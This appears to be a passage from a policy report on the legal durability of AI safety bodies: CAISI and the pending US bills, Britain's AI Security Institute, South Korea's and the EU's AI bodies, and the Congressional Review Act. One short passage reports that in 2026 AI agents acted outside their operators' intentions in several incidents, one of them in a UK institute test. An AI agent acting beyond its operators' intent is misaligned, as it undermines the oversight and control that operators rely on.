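Companies had their own reasons to want the office. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the institute in 2024, and both agreements continued under Trump. OpenAI later urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

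These explanations are inferences, and the evidence is not enough to distinguish between them. They get some support from a comparison with the Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board, which the department abolished in March 2025. That board offered advice from outsiders and had no testers, no agreements with companies and no task that the new administration wanted done. Different secretaries made the two decisions, but the two bodies had nearly the same legal form, so legal form does not explain why only one survived.

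### The strains of 2026

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, to lead the center. The White House removed Burns four days later. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the White House's antipathy toward Anthropic. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) says Burns was fired, whereas Mitchell's article carries a correction withdrawing an earlier statement that Burns would leave CAISI. Chris Fall, an adviser to the deputy commerce secretary, took over the center.

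On 5 May the center announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson said the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements were still in effect. The center had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the three new agreements without explanation. There is no sign that the agreements ended.

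In June, administration officials told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of Congress asked about the missing reports in August, and in November ABC News still described publication as stopped. The pause was not complete, since NIST's site lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The center also continues to publish guidance on how to run evaluations.

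Events that same month showed how little influence the center had within the government. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. CAISI appears to have run tests only days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities involved. According to Transformer, a struggle among White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders was decisive.

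Fall resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official said the appointment had been interim from the start, and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In November the center still had no permanent director.

By then the White House had taken a larger part in running the center. In about April, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage it jointly with the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports this invitation and a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House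 official blamed poor coordination with the department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics of this arrangement fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others argue that working close to the president may bring the staff influence and funding, which the June dispute suggests they need. The pause in publishing makes the critics' fear harder to dismiss. When the center published its results, outsiders could compare them with the administration's statements. Now they might never learn if findings were changed on their way from the testers to the White House.

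The center has therefore lost its permanent leadership, much of its public voice and some of its independence, while keeping its testers and its budget. None of these changes required a statute, a rule or public notice. Several of the accounts rely on anonymous sources, though the vacancy and the resignation are on the record.

### Money and staff

CAISI had about $15 million in 2026. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government technology. Britain's equivalent has six to eight times as much money, depending on whether the loan counts, and more than three times the staff.

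Congress did not guarantee CAISI the $10 million. The explanatory statement for the fiscal 2026 spending law, as quoted by the spending tracker Federal Budget IQ, calls for "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI. Such statements also guide agencies but do not normally bind them. The statement still mattered politically, because a Republican Congress had named the center as a place to spend money.

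The outlook for fiscal 2027 is worse for NIST as a whole. According to NIST, its main research account rose from $857 million in 2025 to $1,249 million in 2026, but funding within it for NIST's own laboratory programs fell slightly, to $844 million. The rest of the account included projects that members of Congress had requested for their districts.

| NIST laboratory programs | Amount |
|---|---|
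| Fiscal 2026, enacted | $844 million |
| Fiscal 2027, administration's request | $729 million |
| Fiscal 2027, House proposal | $725 million |

House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the House cut at $119 million, or about 14%. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the NIST research fields it supports. Negotiators had not settled the final amounts by late November, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

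Some Republicans want the center to have far more funding. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Kratsios told lawmakers CAISI would benefit from more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the House bill to write CAISI into law, said the center probably needs close to $100 million a year.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Obernolte's bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would add a section on the center to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The terms below come from the 16 June draft.

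| Subject | What the bill would fix in law | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The commerce secretary must establish the center within NIST in 60 days | Whether to study moving it elsewhere in the department |
| Director | The secretary must appoint a qualified director within three months | Who serves, for how long, and when the secretary may dismiss them |
| Testing | The center must have a process for voluntary agreements, and must evaluate American and adversaries' models | Which models count as "frontier", and whether companies take part |
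| Publication | The center must publish its voluntary standards and guidelines | Whether it publishes any evaluation |
| Influence | White House discussions among agencies on AI policy must include the director | Whether anyone follows the director's advice |
| Expert hires | Up to 15, outside normal hiring rules, at up to the vice president's salary | The number of other staff |
| Oversight | The secretary must report yearly to two committees of Congress | The goals and measures in the report |
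| Money | Up to $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 | What Congress actually appropriates |

The bill would give the center no power to regulate or enforce. It would keep information from developers secret unless they consented to its release, and bar every level of government from using that information to regulate them. Homeland Security had proposed similar protections for information given to the Cyber Safety Review Board, but paired them with the power to subpoena companies. CAISI would continue to depend on companies' cooperation. The bill also contains no technical definition of a frontier model. The center would have 180 days to publish one and could update it later, which would let the definition keep up with the technology but give each new administration control over what the center examines.

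The draft would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, although the draft's entry for the act's table of contents still has "Standards" instead of "Security".

According to Transformer, codifying the center would help insulate it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to eliminate. The bill would do much more to protect the center from being abolished than from political influence. No secretary could abolish it while the law was in force, but the secretary would choose its director, and the power to appoint normally includes the power to dismiss. Of the five features that Lewis linked to longer agency lives, the bill would give the center only one, a statutory origin.

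The section would also expire five years after enactment. If Congress passed it in early 2027, it would cover the first three years of the next president's term and then lapse unless Congress renewed it. A future secretary could still keep the center open by departmental decision, as is the case now. But one committee chair can easily hold up a renewal, as happened with the information-sharing law of 2015, and an administration that wanted to close the center could present the expiry as Congress's choice.

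The $20 million is one-third more than CAISI had in 2026. In committee, Obernolte called it "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because the right amount was not yet clear, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on expert hires. Transformer's sources attributed the low figure to a House limit on how much a bill can authorize, which in this case was $20 million. The Great American AI Act, which has not been introduced, would authorize $100 million. Meanwhile, House appropriators were proposing to shrink NIST's laboratory programs.

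### Where the two bills stand

The House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. The committee's Republican chair, Brian Babin, promised to work on the funding level before a vote of the full House, but there was no public record of that vote by early December.

The Senate's version is older and broader. Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026 after an earlier version had failed. According to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), the bill would formally establish CAISI to develop voluntary standards, performance benchmarks and evaluations. It would also set up AI testing sites with the national laboratories, offer prizes for solving hard problems, open government datasets and form an alliance with friendly countries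 on standards. Some provisions draw on advice from the National AI Advisory Committee, created through an earlier bill by the same senators. The new version adopts the name and priorities the administration gave the center in 2025, so the conversion has shaped the bill that would make the center permanent.

The Senate bill had not reached a floor vote either. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Support from both parties has led to a unanimous committee vote, but neither bill has yet received time on the floor.

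### What the House bill would have changed

If the House text had been law since the start of 2026, it would have prevented few of that year's events. Lutnick could still have dismissed Burns after four days. The post could still have stayed empty after Fall resigned, because the three-month deadline applies only to the first director. The Commerce Department could still have taken the new agreements off its website, because the bill requires a process for making agreements but not a public list of them.

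The bill would let the director decide whether to pause publishing, so the pause would have been lawful if the director had agreed to it. A White House instruction to stop would have had a weaker legal basis. But a director whom the secretary can dismiss, or an acting director who also runs NIST for the president, has little reason to refuse.

The bill would have made more difference to the center's place in the government. Commerce could not have moved the center out of NIST or formally renamed it without Congress. The department could probably still have lent three officials to the White House and let others report there informally. The director would also have had a legal right to join White House discussions on AI policy, including any on the June export controls. That right would have been hard to enforce, but it would have given Fall grounds to ask to be included.

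Congress could address more of these problems by requiring the center to publish its evaluations, except for classified or commercially sensitive details, and by limiting the secretary's power to dismiss the director. A deadline for filling vacancies would help less, because the school safety board at Homeland Security had a statute too and still lost all its members.

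## AI safety bodies in Britain, South Korea and the European Union

Britain's equivalent of CAISI has no statute either, yet its role has grown since a new party took power in 2024. South Korea and the European Union also began with executive decisions but soon wrote their AI bodies into law. The three differ in how far the executive controls the legislature. A British prime minister normally has a majority in the House of Commons and can pass or repeal a law without opposition votes. South Korea elects its president and its National Assembly separately. The European Commission proposes EU laws, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to them.

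### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. According to OECD's *AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI Safety Institute grew out of that taskforce in November 2023, after an international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute was a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and had no separate legal existence. It tests advanced AI models, often before release, under voluntary arrangements with their developers.

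Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. Soon afterwards Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, told executives from Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta that a coming AI bill would focus on large language models. According to eWeek, a technology news site, the bill would also make the institute an "arm's length government body", which ministers fund and oversee but do not run day to day.

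The government never introduced that bill and instead changed the institute by ministerial decision. In February 2025 Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. *UK AI Security Institute established*, the announcement as republished by the defense trade association ADS, lists the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticized a partnership with the defense ministry's laboratory as a turn toward military uses of AI. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick made a similar change to the American institute.

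After that the two bodies diverged. The British institute is several times larger, with a budget of just under $90 million a year, according to Transformer's comparison. Its testers include "over a hundred" technical experts, according to the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Companies' safety documents suggest that the extra money helps it find more weaknesses. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several that the British institute found, and none from CAISI. The British institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and advises other parts of government.

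Kyle inherited an institute that already had specialist staff and the cooperation of companies. Britain has no leading developer of general-purpose models, so the institute is one of its few sources of influence over the companies that build them. Both are plausible reasons for a Labour government to have kept an institute the Conservatives created, but neither depends on its legal form.

### How a prime minister can reorganize the government

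In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and Labour leader. Technology executives objected when they learned that Burnham might close the science and technology department, as Ingham (2026), in *Burnham's plan to scrap DSIT sparks tech industry revolt*, reports. He closed it anyway. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) shows how he divided its work on 22 July:

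| Responsibility | New home |
|---|---|
| AI strategy, the civil service's use of AI and the AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office |
| Science and innovation | An enlarged business department |
| Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service | An enlarged culture department |

Burnham did all this in his first week, and experts disagreed about it. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes responsibility for technology as scattered across government. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords asked an urgent question about the break-up, but the government had already announced it.

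The prime minister could act so quickly because most British departments rest on the Crown's inherited powers, which ministers now exercise, rather than on acts of Parliament. Many acts give powers to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department, and the law treats all secretaries of state as holders of a single office. A power can therefore move to another department without a change to the act. When contracts, property or named ministers' duties also have to move, the government makes an order under the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975. Parliament can reject such an order, but this is unlikely when the government has a Commons majority. An American president cannot create or abolish a department by executive action alone.

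The institute moved even more easily because it had no statutory duties to transfer. It is now closer to the prime minister. In September its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became its vice-chair and the security adviser to Burnham's new AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends cabinet. This gives the institute more influence than CAISI has had in the White House, but it is the opposite of the arm's-length status that Kyle promised. A later prime minister who distrusted the institute could move or close it just as quickly.

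### What the British evidence on agency survival suggests

*The Politics of Agency Death* (James and colleagues, 2015) examines how long British executive agencies last. These agencies sit within departments but have their own chief executives and published targets, and they mostly run services such as driver licensing. Ministers can create and close them without legislation. The study used survival models, as Lewis did for American agencies, to test whether the risk of closure between 1989 and 2012 rose after a change of government, prime minister or departmental minister, and whether it was higher when the politicians overseeing an agency were not those who had created it.

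Research has found that ministers try to make their mark by closing agencies that earlier ministers set up, especially agencies that get heavy media attention. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better than their predecessors. Agencies that depended less on government budgets were somewhat less likely to close.

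These findings suggest that the AI Security Institute is fairly exposed to closure. It has been through at least three technology secretaries and two changes of prime minister, attracts a great deal of media attention, and is publicly funded. Its skill at finding flaws in models may not protect it. So far, ministers have renamed and moved the institute, which the survival models would not count as closure if they follow Lewis's rule. The comparison with executive agencies is loose, however, because they run established services and most lack the institute's standing with foreign companies and governments.

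The institute has also survived a visible failure. In the summer of 2026, AI agents acted outside their operators' intentions in several incidents, one of them in a test run by the institute. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) said the institute had stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results, and was tightening its test environments. The institute was almost three years old, an age at which Carpenter and Lewis found American agencies most at risk, but the government responded by asking it for more advice on securing AI agents.

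### The promised law and the cyber bill

Narayan's September statement set out several measures in response to the incidents, but none would have put the institute into statute. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

Later in September, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the companies restored access after 17 days. They point out that only legislation could give the institute the power to compel access. A British law might not have been enough, though, since the companies are American and the request came from their own government.

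In October the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers services such as hospitals, energy and transport. This was a faster route than a separate AI bill because the cyber bill was already before Parliament. A month earlier, Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, had reported that ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security. The new clause would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, require developers to run tests, and penalize those that refuse. A foreign developer could fall under the law as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

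In the commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objected that the government had added the clause at the last stage for substantive amendments, leaving Parliament little more than a day to examine it. Smith also worried that such powers would slow Britain's access to the foreign models it relies on, and cited research finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. The complaint about scrutiny is fair. American legislators do much the same when they add AI provisions to the annual defense authorization act, but those provisions usually need support from both parties.

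Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation, meaning detailed rules that ministers make under an act, would follow the clause after consultation with industry. A later government could rewrite those rules without a new act. Passing the clause would also leave open the institute's own legal status, which was the subject of Kyle's promise, because the clause concerns powers over companies.

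*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers to access models. The committee, made up mostly of Labour MPs, also wanted independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reports, and a power to halt a model's release. It argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's. The committee can only make recommendations, and as of early December 2026 the institute remained part of the Cabinet Office without a statute, more than two years after Kyle's promise.

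### What a statute is worth in Britain

A British government could write the institute into law much more easily than the sponsors of the American bills could pass theirs. It controls most of the Commons timetable, needs only a simple majority there, and can eventually override the Lords on most bills. No minority of legislators was blocking the bill, so the long delay was a political choice.

The next government would have the same advantages if it wanted to repeal the law. In 2007 Parliament created the Administrative Justice and Tribunals Council by statute to oversee the system for resolving disputes between citizens and the state. A new government took office in 2010 and passed the Public Bodies Act 2011, which let ministers abolish listed statutory bodies by order. They abolished the council this way in 2013. Lewis's estimate of how much a statute protects an agency is probably too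 high for Britain, because it comes from a system in which repeal usually needs the other party's help.

A statute would still force ministers to defend a closure in Parliament, and courts could hold them to the institute's legal duties until Parliament changed the law. But the larger benefit would be legal powers for the institute, because ministers can create, fund and enlarge it on their own authority, whereas they need an act of Parliament to make a company hand over a model. In the United States, by contrast, the main reason to codify CAISI is to make it harder to close.

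### South Korea's institute and the AI Basic Act

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute on 27 November 2024, six months after hosting the second international AI summit. The science ministry placed it inside a state-funded research body, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. A week later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and the National Assembly impeached him on 14 December. On 26 December the assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1. The act took effect on 22 January 2026.

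Article 12 gives the institute a legal basis. Under it, the science minister "may" operate an AI safety institute to analyze risks, research evaluation methods, work on safety technology and standards, and cooperate with other countries, and the government "may" fund this work within its budget. Because neither provision is mandatory, a minister could close the institute or let its funding run out without breaking the law. Congress's requirement that NIST maintain its AI framework is firmer, as is the bill to codify CAISI.

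Between the vote on the act and the date it took effect, the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, and Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party won the presidential election of June 2025. The institute was still operating when the act came into force. Its survival is weak evidence that the statute protected it, because Lee's party already held a majority in the assembly and had voted for the act. Lee also wanted South Korea to become one of the world's three leading AI powers and had little reason to close a small research body.

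The new government had more influence over the act's duties for companies, which include safety requirements for models above a training compute threshold. It wrote the detailed decree and promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the duties took effect in January 2026.

### The European AI Office

The European Commission created its AI Office by an internal decision in January 2024, while the EU's AI Act was still before the legislature. The act came into force that August and gave the office most of its present work. It supervises companies that make general-purpose AI models, including companies that face extra duties because their models exceed a training compute threshold. The office can demand documents, evaluate models, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.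 The British and American institutes have none of these powers.

Legally, however, these powers belong to the Commission. The act defines the AI Office by reference to the 2024 decision and requires the Commission to entrust the supervision of general-purpose models to it, without limiting the Commission's power to organize itself. A future Commission could therefore merge, rename or divide the office, as Burnham did with his technology department. It could not drop the work, since only the European Parliament and the member states can amend the act.

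### How the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The AI Act also sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, decides who gets credit or controls a medical device. Their developers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, two years after the act came into force, or in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

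The two-year wait was partly meant to give engineers time to write harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the Commission asks European standards bodies to write in support of a law. They are voluntary, but the law presumes that a company following one complies with the duties the standard covers. Without a standard, each company has to work out how much testing or oversight the law requires, and a regulator may disagree.

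In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce the AI standards by April 2025. Their experts, many of whom work for companies that the act covers, decide by consensus. They missed the deadline, and the first of the main drafts went out for public comment only at the end of October 2025. The Commission could have written its own "common specifications" but did not. It also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Some member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies had already called for a two-year pause.

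The act did not make the duties wait for the standards, so only another law could delay them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed one as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. Under the proposal, the duties would begin six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that companies had adequate standards and guidance, or on the end dates in the table if those came first. This would have let the Commission decide when the duties began, but Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates.

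| Duties | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review, a legal news site, reported in July 2026 that the amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. The process took about eight months, which is fast for EU legislation.

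Opponents of America's information-sharing law only had to prevent a vote, but opponents of the high-risk duties had to win one. They succeeded partly because letting the duties take effect on schedule would have been unattractive even to some supporters of the act. Companies would have owed duties that no standard explained, in countries that had not all appointed enforcers. It also helped that no job applicant had yet used the duties to challenge a decision and no regulator had built its work around them, while the companies facing the costs were already organized.

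The late standards gave lawmakers a practical reason for delay but do not fully explain it. Many governments and companies also wanted lighter rules so that European firms could compete in AI, and the Commission had chosen not to use its fallback power. Fixed dates make another delay harder because it would require another law, but they do not ensure that the standards will be ready by December 2027.

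## The Congressional Review Act and the repeal of the broadband privacy rules

The European Union had to pass a new law to postpone its high-risk AI duties, whereas the US Congress has a shortcut for canceling recent federal agency rules. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, the Senate can vote to repeal such a rule by simple majority, without first needing 60 votes to close debate, although the House and the president must also agree. In 2017 Congress used the act to repeal internet privacy rules that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet companies, had adopted five months earlier. The repeal also restricted later FCC rules, because the act forbids an agency to reissue a repealed rule in "substantially the same" form.

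### How Congress repeals a rule

The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The agency sends the rule to both houses and to the GAO before it takes effect. A major rule, such as one with an economic effect of $100 million a year, must then wait at least 60 days.
2. Members have 60 days to introduce a resolution of disapproval. This count includes weekends but skips long recesses. The act fixes the resolution's wording, so Congress can only reject the rule, not amend it.
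3. In the Senate, 30 senators can pull the resolution out of committee after 20 days. Any senator can then call it up, debate lasts ten hours at most, and a simple majority decides. This fast track is open for 60 days on which the Senate meets, which can take many months. The House has no special procedure, but its majority already controls the floor.
4. The president signs or vetoes the resolution.
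5. If the resolution becomes law, the rule loses its force at once, and the law treats it as though it had never taken effect.

Few presidents will sign a repeal of their own agencies' rules, so the act matters most just after a change of president. If Congress ends its session before the 60 days have passed, both clocks restart in the next session, on the 15th day each house meets. A new Congress can therefore repeal rules from the last months of the previous administration, and the new president has no reason to protect them.

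The act also states that no "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it is subject to judicial review. Several appeals courts have read this broadly and refused to strike down rules that agencies failed to submit to Congress. A few trial courts have read it to cover only what Congress does, which would let judges review what agencies do or fail to do under the act.

### The broadband privacy rules

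In 2015 the FCC classified internet access as a telecommunications service. This brought internet providers under a privacy statute that Congress had written for telephone companies. It also put them outside the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices but has no power over telecommunications carriers. On 27 October 2016 the FCC's three Democrats outvoted its two Republicans to adopt privacy rules for the providers.

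The rules would have required broadband providers such as Comcast and Verizon to get a customer's consent before using or sharing sensitive information for purposes such as advertising. Sensitive information included precise location, health and financial details, browsing history and the content of messages. Providers could have used or shared less sensitive information, such as an email address, unless the customer objected. They would also have had to explain what they collected, take reasonable steps to secure it, and tell customers about harmful data breaches within 30 days. They could not have refused service to people who withheld consent.

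Providers complained that Google and Facebook also tracked people's browsing but answered only to the FTC, whose approach was looser. Supporters of the rules replied that a provider can see most of what a household does online, and that many households have little choice of provider.

The government published the rules on 2 December 2016, too late for the 60-day review period to run out before the outgoing Congress ended. By March 2017 the FCC had a Republican majority, which suspended the data security requirement a day before it was due to take effect. The Senate voted for repeal by 50 to 48 on 23 March, and the House by 215 to 205 on 28 March, with 15 Republicans opposed. Trump signed the resolution on 3 April.

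The consent requirements were due to start in December 2017 at the earliest. As with the EU's high-risk AI duties, nobody had come to rely on them yet.

### What the FCC could do afterwards

The FCC could still enforce the privacy statute against individual companies, but it could not bring back the same rules without a new law. In December 2017 it reversed its 2015 classification of broadband as a telecommunications service, which returned internet providers to the FTC's jurisdiction. The FTC could punish providers for breaking their privacy promises, but no federal rule required them to ask for consent. States could still act, and in 2019 Maine passed a law requiring providers to get consent before using or selling customers' data.

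The act does not define "substantially the same", and for almost three decades no court did either. Agencies tested its limits cautiously. In 2017 Congress repealed a Labor Department rule on drug tests for people claiming unemployment benefits. Two years later the department issued a version that gave states more flexibility, and Congress did not repeal it.

The first court ruling on the phrase "substantially the same" concerned an FCC data breach rule. The commission issued the rule in 2024, and it was narrower than the repealed one, covering only breaches at telecommunications companies (Hart-Curran 2026, *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*). Industry groups sued, arguing that the 2017 repeal had forbidden it. In August 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule by two votes to one.

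The majority first decided it could hear the case, because the FCC had issued the new rule under its ordinary powers and not under the review act. It then compared the whole 2016 package with the whole 2024 rule and found that they differed in scope. It added that the breach provisions themselves differed, because the 2024 rule covered telephone relay services for people with hearing or speech impairments, gave companies more choice in how to notify customers, and exempted some good-faith access to data.

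The dissenting judge compared only the breach sections and found the changes trivial. In the dissent's view, repealing a rule rejects each of its parts, and the majority had shown agencies how to evade a repeal by making minor edits. The decision may not last. The industry groups asked the full court to rehear the case, and the FCC, again under Republican control, had the case paused while it reviewed the 2024 rule. If the FCC withdraws the rule, the court may vacate the decision.

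### The number of repeals

Congress had repealed 43 rules by the start of October 2026. The table uses the dates in the GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*.

| Year signed | Repeals | President | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | George W. Bush | Ergonomic standards for workplaces |
| 2017 | 15 | Trump | Broadband privacy |
| 2018 | 1 | Trump | Guidance on discrimination in car loans |
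| 2021 | 3 | Biden | A rule loosening methane limits for oil and gas companies |
| 2025 | 22 | Trump | Federal supervision of payment apps |
| 2026, to October | 1 | Trump | A 20-year ban on new mineral leasing in a Minnesota forest |

Hart-Curran and others date all 16 of the repeals in Trump's first term to 2017, but he signed the last one in May 2018.

Two of the 2025 repeals concerned digital technology. One removed a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that would have let the bureau inspect large payment apps, including those of technology companies, much as it inspects big banks. The other removed an Internal Revenue Service rule requiring some cryptocurrency trading services to report their customers' sales. Both agencies had issued their rules in December 2024, weeks before Biden left office. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*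 classifies 18 of the 22 repealed actions as environmental.

Most late rules survive. The article's author, Richard Revesz, led the White House office that reviewed agency rules under Biden. By his account, agencies issued more than 100 major rules after the August 2024 cutoff without a court deadline, and Congress repealed only two that his office had reviewed. That figure reflects well on his own office and leaves out repealed rules that the office did not review. Planning also contributed, since the administration had finished its most important rules earlier in 2024.

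Court deadlines produced worse results. Advocacy groups had sued to force agencies to issue five of the repealed rules, and the deadlines fell late in Biden's term. Congress repealed the rules within months, which left the agencies less able to try again.

Repealing a rule can also affect a program that Congress created by statute. In March 2025 Congress repealed the rule for collecting a charge on methane emissions, which the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 had ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to impose. The charge was still law, but the rule explaining how companies should comply was gone. An AI statute that left its details to an agency would be vulnerable in the same way.

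### How the act's reach grew

Thirteen of the 22 repeals in 2025 followed the usual route. In the other nine, Congress repealed actions that the agencies had never treated as rules.

Six of these were decisions about managing federal land. When members of Congress think an agency should have submitted an action for review, they can ask the GAO whether it counts as a rule. If the GAO says yes, the Senate's 60-day clock starts when the *Congressional Record* publishes the opinion, however old the action is. Congress had used this method for the car loan guidance, which was five years old when Trump signed its repeal. In 2025 the GAO found that the land plans were rules, and Congress repealed plans dating back to April 2022. Revesz sees no limit on how far back this could reach, except perhaps the act's passage in 1996.

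The other three were waivers the EPA had granted under the Clean Air Act, allowing California to set stricter vehicle emission standards than the federal ones. Biden's EPA did not send the waivers to Congress, and the GAO had agreed in 2023 that such a decision was not a rule. Trump's EPA submitted them in February 2025 anyway. The GAO repeated its opinion in March, and in April the Senate parliamentarian, the chamber's nonpartisan adviser on procedure, agreed. Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025) reports that on 21 May the Senate's Republican majority decided, through a series of procedural votes, that the waivers were rules. The Senate voted to repeal them the next day, and Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June.

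These votes let a Senate majority decide what the Act covers. If 51 senators can decide that an agency's decision on one state's request is a rule, they can also use the Act's fast-track procedure against many licenses and permits. In April 2026 the Senate set aside another objection of this kind and voted 50 to 49 to repeal the three-year-old Minnesota leasing ban.

The EPA submitted six more California waivers to Congress in June and July 2026. In September Judge Beryl Howell found that the agency had acted unlawfully by relabeling waivers as rules. She called the agency's claims that the waivers were rules and that it had not reclassified them "irreconcilable", according to Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA’s Attempt to Revoke Six of California’s Waivers*. The Senate still voted 51 to 46 on 3 December to repeal a waiver covering ships in port (Incumbent, *H.J. Res. 210*, 2026). Newsroom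 America's *Newsom Blasts Senate Republicans Over Vote to Overturn California Port Air Rules* (2026) reports that Congress also voted to overturn a waiver for harbor craft. If Trump signs both resolutions, the number of repeals in 2026 will rise to three.

For AI policy, the wider reading matters most for guidance, because the act's definition of a rule can include nonbinding documents. If Congress opposed some past AI guidance, it could ask the GAO to classify that guidance as a rule and then repeal it, which would also restrict later administrations. The act does not cover presidential orders or most decisions about an agency's internal organization, so Congress could not use it to close CAISI.

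### The AI chip export rule

An administration that can withdraw a rule by itself does not need Congress to repeal it. On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which controlled exports of advanced AI chips worldwide. Eighteen close allies would face few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes would remain largely cut off. Most other countries could import only a limited number of chips unless the buyers met security conditions. The rule also restricted exports of unpublished weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, for the most powerful models.

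Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. Chipmakers objected that the limits would push buyers toward Chinese suppliers. On 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The department argued that the rule would stifle innovation and damage relations with the countries in the middle group.

Dropping the framework was much easier than repealing an ordinary rule because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the usual requirement to take public comments first. The department could drop it as quickly as Biden's officials had issued it, so in practice the rule was little more durable than an executive order.

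Congress could have used the review act against the chip rule but had no need to. A future commerce secretary could issue nearly the same chip controls without approval from Congress, whereas the FCC would need a new law to restore its 2016 privacy rules. Opponents who want to keep a rule from being reissued therefore have a reason to seek a repeal in Congress even when a sympathetic agency would withdraw it.

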